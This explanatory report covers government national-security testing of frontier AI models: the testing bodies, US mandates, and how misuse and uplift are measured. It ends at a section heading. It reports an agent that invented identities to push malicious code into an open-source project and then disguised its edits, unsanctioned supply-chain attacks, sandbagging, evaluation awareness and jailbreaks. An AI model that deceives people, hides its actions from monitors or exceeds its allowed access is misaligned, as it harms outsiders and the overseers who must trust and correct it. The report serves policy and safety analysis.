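# Misuse and misalignment in government national-security testing of frontier AI models

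## What misuse and misalignment mean, and which bodies test AI models for governments

Governments test frontier AI models to find out how they could affect national security. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testers ask the model questions about chemistry or biology, have it try to break into simulated networks, and give it long assignments to carry out with software tools. The United Kingdom set up an institute for this testing in 2023, and the United States set up its own soon after. US defence, intelligence and nuclear-weapons agencies now take part.

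The testing raises two questions. The first is whether the tests look mainly at what a model would let an attacker do, or also at what the model does against the wishes of the people running it. The second is how useful the results can be to the developers who would have to fix a model, or to regulators, the public and other countries, given that many of the results are secret.

### One intrusion with two possible causes

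Suppose an intruder gets into a company's network through a supply-chain attack, by hiding malicious code in a free software package that the company installs. Suppose also that an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and takes many steps by itself, chose the package, wrote the code and persuaded the package's volunteer maintainer to accept it.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computer systems. If a criminal told it to, that is misuse, which is harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool. If its operator had set a different task and the agent broke in to finish it, that is misalignment, which is when a model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer and operator did not intend. The company's loss is the same either way, but the remedies differ. With misuse, the model can refuse the request, and the person who made it can be banned or prosecuted. With misalignment,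 the request may be harmless, so a filter that checks requests would not catch the problem.

Something close to the second version happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, in 122 runs across seven models. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody at the institute had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

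It is less clear how much of this to attribute to the model. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to solve in the intended way, but in others the agent went out of bounds even though it had all the instructions it needed. AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world.

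The line between misalignment and mistake is even less clear in four other incidents, which Anthropic reviewed in an alignment assessment of its own models. Testers had told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company because its instructions describe the company as fictional has made a factual error that its testers caused. Inventing identities to get past a human reviewer is harder to excuse as a mistake, unless the agent also thought the reviewer was part of the exercise. Both cases count as misalignment if the definition depends on what the operator intended, but a definition based on what the model understood would put them in different categories.

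A single event can involve both misuse and misalignment. For example, a criminal may direct an AI agent to attack one firm, and the agent may then attack a second without being told to.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when it tries or when someone pushes it to. Propensity is how often a model does something unprompted under stated conditions. To find the limit of a capability, testers give the model tools, time and many attempts, and they often use a safeguards-off model, a version with its refusals and filters reduced or removed. To measure propensity, they set the conditions that interest them and count how often the model does the thing without prompting.

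The count of unsanctioned actions means little without the test conditions, as the AISI incident shows. The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5's rate does not measure its general propensity to attack strangers, because AISI had designed the exercise to measure capability and some prompts were faulty. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The institute declined to say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

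Put together, the two distinctions give four kinds of test. For the intrusion in the example, they would ask the following.

| | Capability | Propensity |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | On a tester's order and with safeguards off, can the model break into the network, or help a beginner to do it? | When a person asks for help with the break-in and the normal safeguards are on, how often does the model help? |
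| **Misalignment** | On a tester's order, can the model do what an agent outside human control would need to do, such as leave its test environment, copy itself to other machines or hide from monitoring? | Given an ordinary task and no such order, how often does the model break in, deceive people or sabotage the work? |

In the misuse row, a person's request is one of the stated conditions. The tester wants to know whether the model goes along with it "unprompted", meaning without further pressure or trickery.

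A chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre falls into both cells of that row. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, which is a finding about capability. The finding about propensity surprised Scale's research lead more. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it usually still answered, and its willingness did not vary with the balance of risk and benefit. Scale also wanted to learn about uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's success at a task over the tools they would otherwise have, but the scores it reported grade the models' answers and do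 not show what a novice could do with them.

Misalignment has its own published tests, most visibly from the UK institute. AISI released RepliBench in April 2025 to measure whether models can copy themselves without human help, and SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of the sealed environments in which testers run them. Both measure capability, so they cannot show whether a model would do these things without being told to. To test propensity, the institute examined in April 2026 whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

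### Testing before release, and testing in secret

In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives testers access to a model before the public gets it. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, covers agreements for this testing and for assessment after deployment. Under these agreements, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. The arrangement is voluntary. Testers can report their findings to the developer, who may then fix the model before or after launch. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened their models to American and British government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

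Testing a model just before public launch makes sense for misuse, because most criminals cannot use the model until it is released. It works less well for misalignment, because a developer's own staff may use a new model inside the company before release, and an agent could act outside its permitted limits there before it is tested. The agents in the AISI incident ran in configurations that were not for sale. AISI drew the same lesson, warning of harm from capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

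Classification is a government's system for restricting information whose release could damage national security. It limits who may read a document, usually to people with a security clearance who need the information for their work, and it confines the work to approved premises and computers. There, officials can compare a model's answers with real weapons data or intrusion methods, which they could not type into a company's ordinary service. People without a clearance are excluded, and they can include the engineers who built the model.

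How much of the American testing takes place in classified environments is uncertain. NIST says the May 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments", but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in them. Neither gave a number or a share of the evaluations. Apart from classification, testers also have reason to keep tests secret because models learn from widely distributed ones. Scale withheld the DualChem data for this reason, to keep the scores meaningful. Outsiders can see mandates, agreements and selected results but not the test suites, so any judgment of what governments test for rests on partial information.

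### The testing bodies

The main point of contact for developers in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in June 2025, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements. MeriTalk dates those with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then, according to NIST, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

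CAISI has made only some of its results public. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads "unclassified evaluations" and works with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluations and methods. It has published assessments of Chinese models, including NIST's April 2026 summary of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and joint work with UK AISI, including tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. These publications cover a small part of its 40 evaluations. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that, according to two former officials, its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

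CAISI also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of agency experts that the government formed in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part. Their experts may join CAISI's evaluations, so the taskforce shares the centre's access to models. As far as the public record shows, the taskforce's risk assessments have stayed inside government.

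The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, has a seat on the taskforce. It also runs an AI Security Center, which it set up in 2023 to help defence agencies and their contractors use AI securely. The taskforce is the NSA's only documented route to models under test, and evidence of any other access is limited to reports. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, reports that the NSA is using Anthropic's Mythos model despite Pentagon warnings about it. If true, this would show the agency using a model for its own work but would reveal little about how it tests models. Its test results will probably be secret.

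The Energy Department is responsible for nuclear weapons through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that maintains the American stockpile. NIST listed the department and ten of its national laboratories as founding members of TRAINS and did not mention the NNSA separately. One of the ten is the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). Jessica Baweja, a psychologist who represents it on the taskforce, said that members evaluate models before deployment and can help determine whether people could use them "for harmful activities" (PNNL, 2024). That describes misuse, though she also spoke more broadly of any risks to the public. Much of what the laboratories know about weapons design is classified by law, and results that draw on it are likely to be secret too.

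The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, joined TRAINS through both its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA. Its interest differs from CAISI's because it is a customer. An armed force that uses a model needs assurance, meaning evidence that the system is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the last two qualities are closely related to misalignment. The department also has a role in federal coordination. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the leaders of the new Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The public has little evidence of what the department's own tests find.

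UK AISI is a civilian body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It obtains models through voluntary cooperation, and the British government has agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with it. Developers let it disable their cyber filters for testing. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Granados Hernández, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, traces its partnership with Washington to Britain's place in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing network of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Despite these links, AISI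 publishes far more than its American counterparts do on both misuse and misalignment, and it made its own July 2026 incident public within ten days of discovering it. What it shares with the intelligence agencies is not public.

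## What the mandates tell government testers to look for

American testers take their instructions from presidential orders and memoranda, Commerce Department statements, and voluntary agreements with developers. Between October 2024 and September 2026, officials produced eight such documents on how to test or control AI models. Nearly all cover cyberattacks or weapons. Only some address misalignment, mostly indirectly. The White House Accord of September 2026 addresses it most clearly, but leaves the checking to the companies.

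The mandates are imperfect evidence of what testers do. Several of their lists are open-ended, so testers may go beyond them. Biden's 2024 memorandum also had a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for the memorandum that replaced Biden's.

### Hazard lists from 2024 to May 2026

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25, 2024), which President Biden signed that October, put CAISI in charge of the government's voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release. The risks CAISI had to assess included cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Within 180 days, it had to seek tests of at least two models to find out whether they could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

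The memorandum's items on autonomy come closer to misalignment than anything in the later American texts on release testing, but they concern capability. They do not distinguish a model that carries out an attack by itself after a criminal sets it going from one that starts the attack unprompted, so a tester could have satisfied the memorandum without measuring propensity at all. The tests would still have involved giving models long tasks without human help, where unsanctioned behaviour is easier to notice than in question-and-answer tests.

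The classified assignments in NSM-25 were narrower. The NSA had 120 days to build a capability for rapid classified testing of whether models could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The tests had to assess how far AI systems, "if misused", could accelerate cyberattacks. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, received a similar task for nuclear and radiological risks and had to finish its initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Its experts would test the model roughly as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more of its abilities. For chemical and biological weapons, agencies first had to write a roadmap for classified evaluations. No agency received a published assignment to test system autonomy, the hazard nearest to misalignment, in a classified setting, so that work was left to a civilian centre's unclassified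 tests.

The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" when it renamed the centre in June 2025. It gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples and dropped system autonomy from the list. It also told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems, including whether adversaries' models might contain backdoors or other covert malicious behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. Such a model could act against the wishes of an American agency using it. But if the developer planted the backdoor, the model is doing what its developer intended, so this is sabotage by a person rather than misalignment. The two can call for similar tests, because in both cases the tester is looking for behaviour that ordinary use does not reveal.

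Trump did not rescind NSM-25 until June 2026. CAISI therefore worked for a year under both that Biden memorandum, which listed autonomy, and a Commerce Department statement that omitted it. Its unpublished evaluations from that year might show which list its testers followed.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) widened the list of weapons, recommending that CAISI and agencies with relevant expertise evaluate frontier models for risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Elsewhere it recommended research on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), AI control and robustness, on the grounds that officials cannot easily rely on unpredictable models in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan therefore treated a model's behaviour mainly as a research problem for government users, and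 did not recommend testing that behaviour before release.

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI carried out a pledge from that plan, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Anthropic and OpenAI also renegotiated their 2024 agreements to reflect the plan and the commerce secretary's directives. Public accounts of the agreements refer to national-security risks in general, which can include misalignment, but this does not oblige anyone to test for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer.

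### The 30-day procedure in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* described the order as a response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models. It reported that an early unsigned draft would have made government review mandatory, and that a draft Trump turned down in May would have allowed 90 days of access.

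Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to design the procedure: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). The Commerce Department, which had led under NSM-25, became one of several bodies that the three departments had to consult.

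The procedure begins with classified tests that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies then set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order leaves the determination to the NSA director, who consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The order does not make clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model has passed it. Outsiders cannot check the tests or the threshold.

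A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". This window comes earlier than news reports often suggest, since they describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public in November, government access could begin on 1 September. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the framework.

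Developers also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have a model that can find them. Anthropic had already done something similar in April, when it gave selected partners early access to Mythos. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

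The last part of the section rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order gives the government no power to delay the release of a model it finds dangerous, though the government may have other means. A Congressional Research Service briefing mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' willingness to cooperate. It also warned that the voluntary review could miss risks if major developers decline to join, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short.

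The threshold depends on hacking ability, whether or not a model obeys its operators, so a misaligned model that hacks poorly would fall below it. Knowledge of biology or chemistry doesn't affect the designation, so tests for biological and chemical risks still depend on CAISI's agreements.

Section 4 of the order is also written for cases where a person is behind the harm. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, including by "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully. This directive fits a criminal who sends an agent into a company's network, but it is harder to apply to the people who ran the agent in AISI's July 2026 incident, because they had not asked it to deceive a maintainer or put malicious code into a real project.

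### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House arranged to brief companies on 4 August. The official who confirmed this did not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

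People familiar with the plans told the news site Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework before the August meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the framework may have changed which agencies run the tests more than what they test for. Semafor pointed out that secrecy would force a company outside the briefing to decide whether to join the scheme without having seen its terms.

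The government has not published a list of participants. At the end of August the NSA's deputy director declined to say which companies were taking part, although the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The five companies with announced CAISI agreements are likely candidates, but those agreements do not commit them to the new framework. Meta, one of the firms awaiting details in August, is not among the five. It is also unknown how many models the NSA director has designated, if any, and what the agencies do when a model passes the threshold.

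CAISI has a role in the framework, but its position is unsettled. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Under the order, the NSA director consults both men's offices about covered models. If the move goes ahead, the two men would therefore advise on the classified threshold while overseeing senior staff from the civilian testing centre.

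Stanciuc noted that the agencies completed the framework only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. None of the public accounts mentions a test of whether an agent stays within its instructions. Such a test would have gone beyond the order, which asked only for a benchmark of cyber capability, although companies and agencies could have agreed to add one.

### Assurance for the systems that agencies use

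On 5 June 2026, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinded NSM-25 and set rules for the AI that defence and intelligence agencies themselves use. Release testing under the order covers what a model could do for an attacker, while assurance under NSPM-11 covers whether a system will do what the agency running it wants. This division predates the Trump administration, since NSM-25 had already excluded CAISI from evaluating AI for the government's own national-security use and left that work to the agencies concerned.

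Assurance had become a practical matter by then. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum. These agreements are separate from the testing agreements that CAISI signed the same month.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each term. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones its designers did not intend it for. Steerability is the ability to influence how a system works internally so that it pursues the objectives people set for it.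 Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action.

Suppose a military logistics office uses an AI agent to plan deliveries to a base. To check reliability, a tester could give the agent hundreds of similar planning tasks and count the failures. For robustness, the tester could supply outdated maps or plant false messages in the agent's inbox. For steerability, the office could change the objective from saving time to saving fuel and see whether the plans change accordingly. For controllability, the office could test whether staff can notice a bad order and reverse it before the trucks leave.

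An agent could pass all of these checks and still be misaligned. The steerability check shows that the agent responds to a new objective while someone is watching, but not that it has no other objective. The controllability check assumes that the agent does not interfere with the monitoring. The agent in the AISI incident edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and a check that only confirmed the existence of logs and an off switch would not have caught this. A strict reading of the definitions would require testers to look for hidden objectives and to see whether staff can still detect and stop an agent that is trying to evade them. Under a lenient reading, the logistics exercise would be enough. The memorandum does not specify which reading applies.

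Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, leans towards the demanding reading. In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he takes the standard to mean that a system follows the commander's intent and that staff can control it when it drifts. He writes that an agency would test the system before deployment, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. He adds that the value of a standard depends on the means to verify it.

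The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen connects this requirement to a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The requirement protects the armed forces from a supplier that withdraws its product during a conflict, but it could also slow the repair of a misaligned model. A developer that discovers deceptive behaviour in its model can normally correct or withdraw the model at once, but if the requirement covers that model, the developer would first need the government's approval.

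The memorandum's definition of AI incident response has the same gap. It covers intentional or unintentional "performance degradation" and the loss or leakage of data, with technical malfunctions and hostile attacks as examples. An agent that completes its assignment well by breaking into another office's computer has not obviously lost performance or data. Officials might still treat this as a malfunction, but the definition leaves unclear whether it is one.

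Defence testing has long included developmental testing, in which engineers check a system against its specification, and operational testing, in which its intended users try it in realistic conditions. For weapons with autonomous functions, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires that the system function as anticipated against an adversary that adapts, and that designers reduce the chance of failures that lead to unintended attacks. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update the directive.

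These methods work best when a system has a defined job, such as a missile with a list of targets and conditions that testers can sample. A general-purpose model may do tasks as different as drafting a memo and operating software, and its supplier may replace it with a new version within months. Testing under normal field conditions also gives less assurance if a model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises a test and may behave differently because of it.

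NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standardised methods for testing and evaluation. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The methods go first to two White House officials for review and will be published only "where appropriate" and at suitable classification levels, so the public may never see a complete test method for the four qualities. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range for national-security uses, if Congress provides the money.

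Existing public methods cover parts of the problem. Researchers routinely measure reliability by repeating tasks and robustness by changing the inputs. AISI's tests of self-copying and escape from sealed environments bear on controllability, since they measure skills an agent would need to get beyond its operators' reach. Assurance also has to help an agency decide what score is good enough for a particular military use, and these tests do not set that threshold.

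Mondaq's legal commentary *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) predicts that the government will turn NSPM-11's principles into contract requirements. Suppliers that repeatedly violate those principles risk losing their contracts, a means of enforcement that the June order lacks. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum continues more of Biden's policy on national-security agencies' use of AI than it changes, but he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to keep the commitments on accountability.

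### The White House Accord and the full list

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also agreed to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This second commitment covers an agent that breaks into a network on its own initiative, even during training, before any release.

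The Accord relies on four layers of control for each company, none of which includes a government tester. The developer monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls, and a board committee receives the reports. The companies will meet to agree on standards, but the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The document is one page long and voluntary, and it says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

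The Accord would let an external auditor run propensity tests that the American mandates do not require, or only confirm that the company follows its own procedures. The auditor's results would go to the company's board, and CAISI would see them only if the company chose to share them.

The table compares the eight texts. "Binding" means binding on the agencies that received instructions, because none of the texts requires developers to submit a model for testing before release.

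| Text | Hazards named | Misaligned behaviour | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 (rescinded June 2026) | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks; system autonomy | Partly, as a capability for autonomous malicious behaviour and for automating the building of similar models | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
| CAISI mandate, June 2025 | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical; flaws in foreign models | Only covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' models | Binding on CAISI, voluntary for developers |
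| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; foreign models | Research on control and interpretability, with no test before release | Policy recommendations |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | National-security risks in general | No public mention | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | None | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
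| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Failures of systems in agency use; interference by suppliers or adversaries | Indirectly, through "steerable" and "controllable" | Binding on agencies; reaches suppliers through contracts |
| Framework, August 2026 | Offensive cyber capability, according to press accounts | Unknown | Voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking or access | Yes, including "alignment" by name | Voluntary, with company and external auditors |

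Testing for nuclear risk also has a weaker public basis than before. NSM-25 assigned the Energy Department to test models for nuclear and radiological risk, and neither of the June 2026 texts repeats that assignment. The department may well continue this testing under its general responsibility for nuclear weapons, or under classified instructions.

### The British remit and the reasons for a narrower American list

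The British government gave its institute a wider list from the start. Its November 2023 paper introducing AISI covered both loss of control and dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For loss of control, the institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, replicate on their own or adapt to human attempts to intervene. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they put more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept loss of control in its work and released its test of self-copying two months later.

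AISI's access to models is also voluntary, so AISI and CAISI differ less in legal power than in the subjects and resources their governments have chosen. Congress allocates CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP. A centre of that size would have trouble covering everything on the British list even if told to.

American officials have justified their narrower list partly by the strength of the evidence. The Commerce Department's phrase "demonstrable risks" suggests that testers should begin with hazards they can show to be real. This is sensible for a small centre, but it does not clearly exclude misalignment. The list includes biological weapons even though no publicly known biological attack has depended on an AI model, so "demonstrable" presumably means that testers can show that a model has the relevant ability. AISI has done this for self-copying and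 for escape from test environments, and its July incident was an example of deception outside a simulation.

A second reason is the fear of slowing the industry. In the order, Trump said that his administration refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the White House complained that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". This fear helps explain the voluntary design and the short access period. It is a weaker reason for choosing one hazard over another, because a developer could also decline a voluntary misalignment test. The burden would fall on the testers, since long propensity tests would compete with cyber tests for the same 30 days.

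Agencies' existing expertise probably explains more. NSM-25 asked agencies to run classified tests in their own areas, and the Action Plan also relied on agencies with relevant knowledge. The NSA has expertise in intrusions, as the Energy Department's laboratories do in nuclear weapons. No agency has comparable secret knowledge about models that disobey their operators. Developers, independent researchers and AISI have most of the experience in that area. NSPM-11 orders agencies to prioritise research on steerability and controllability, which may in time give defence and intelligence testers more expertise of their own.

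## How tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks work

A government might want to know whether a new model would help a person with no scientific training produce a dangerous virus. Its testers first decide which kind of attacker they are worried about. They get a version of the model that will answer their questions, get the best work they can from it, and score that work. Then they compare the result with what the same kind of person could do without the model, judge whether the difference is large enough to matter, and report it. Tests for help with cyberattacks follow much the same steps, with different tasks and a different comparison.

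### Choosing the attacker

A beginner needs explanations, a list of steps and help when something goes wrong. A state laboratory employs people who don't need that help, so a model is useful to it only if the model can do something those people can't, or do their work much faster. The same model could be a serious help to one attacker and useless to the other, so a test written for beginners would reveal little about how much the model would help a laboratory.

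Next the testers turn the threat into tasks they can run safely. They cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they might choose a harmless virus that takes similar skills to produce. For cyberattacks they build a mock company network. These substitutes leave out some obstacles a real attacker would face. Volunteers in a stocked laboratory don't have to buy materials without attracting attention, and a mock network may have no security staff.

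### Getting the model's best work

Developers protect a public model in layers. System-level safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers that scan requests and block the dangerous ones. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model itself. A safeguards-off test may remove only some of these layers. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, the testers ran American models with the system-level safeguards disabled but left the trained-in refusals in place. If a model still refused some tasks, its score would understate its ability.

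Testers switch safeguards off because an attacker may get past them. A jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions, sometimes works. Users can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. A safeguards-off score estimates the help an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. Testers need a separate run on the public version to find out how well the safeguards work. CAISI ran both tests for the GLM-5.2 report.

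Removing a model's safeguards doesn't guarantee that it will perform at its best. Testers also have to find good prompts, supply useful tools and allow enough computing time, a process they call elicitation. For example, when CAISI left out a custom prompt that GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had recommended for mathematics, the scores fell by 5 to 10%.

Computing time matters more in long cyber tasks. Testers usually limit it by capping tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task on the institute's narrower cyber tests, which lets it compare models over time. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth every time. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for its simulated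 network attack and expects that scores would keep rising with more.

A weak result can mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model is sandbagging, meaning deliberately scoring below its ability. Testers should therefore treat a score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, though it can exaggerate the danger when the tasks are easier than their real-world equivalents.

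### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Uplift compares two success rates. Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed at a task with the model, and p₀ the share who succeed without it. Then:

- uplift ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
- uplift difference = p₁ − p₀

The ratio and the difference can give different impressions. If a model raises success from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 20 percentage points. If it raises success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the ratio is 3 but the difference is 0.2 points. Among 1,000 people who try, the first model would add about 200 successes and the second would add two. To estimate how many more attacks to expect, an agency needs the difference and a guess at how many people will try. It also has to weigh the harm, since two extra successes with a pandemic virus could be worse than 200 minor break-ins.

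The ratio is undefined when nobody succeeds without the model, because that means dividing by zero. When success rates are low, one or two lucky participants can change the ratio a great deal.

Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use. FedScoop's report on the DualChem chemistry test described uplift as help beyond what a person already knows. By that standard, uplift includes facts that the person could have found with a search engine. A fairer comparison gives both groups the internet and only one group the AI.

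### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

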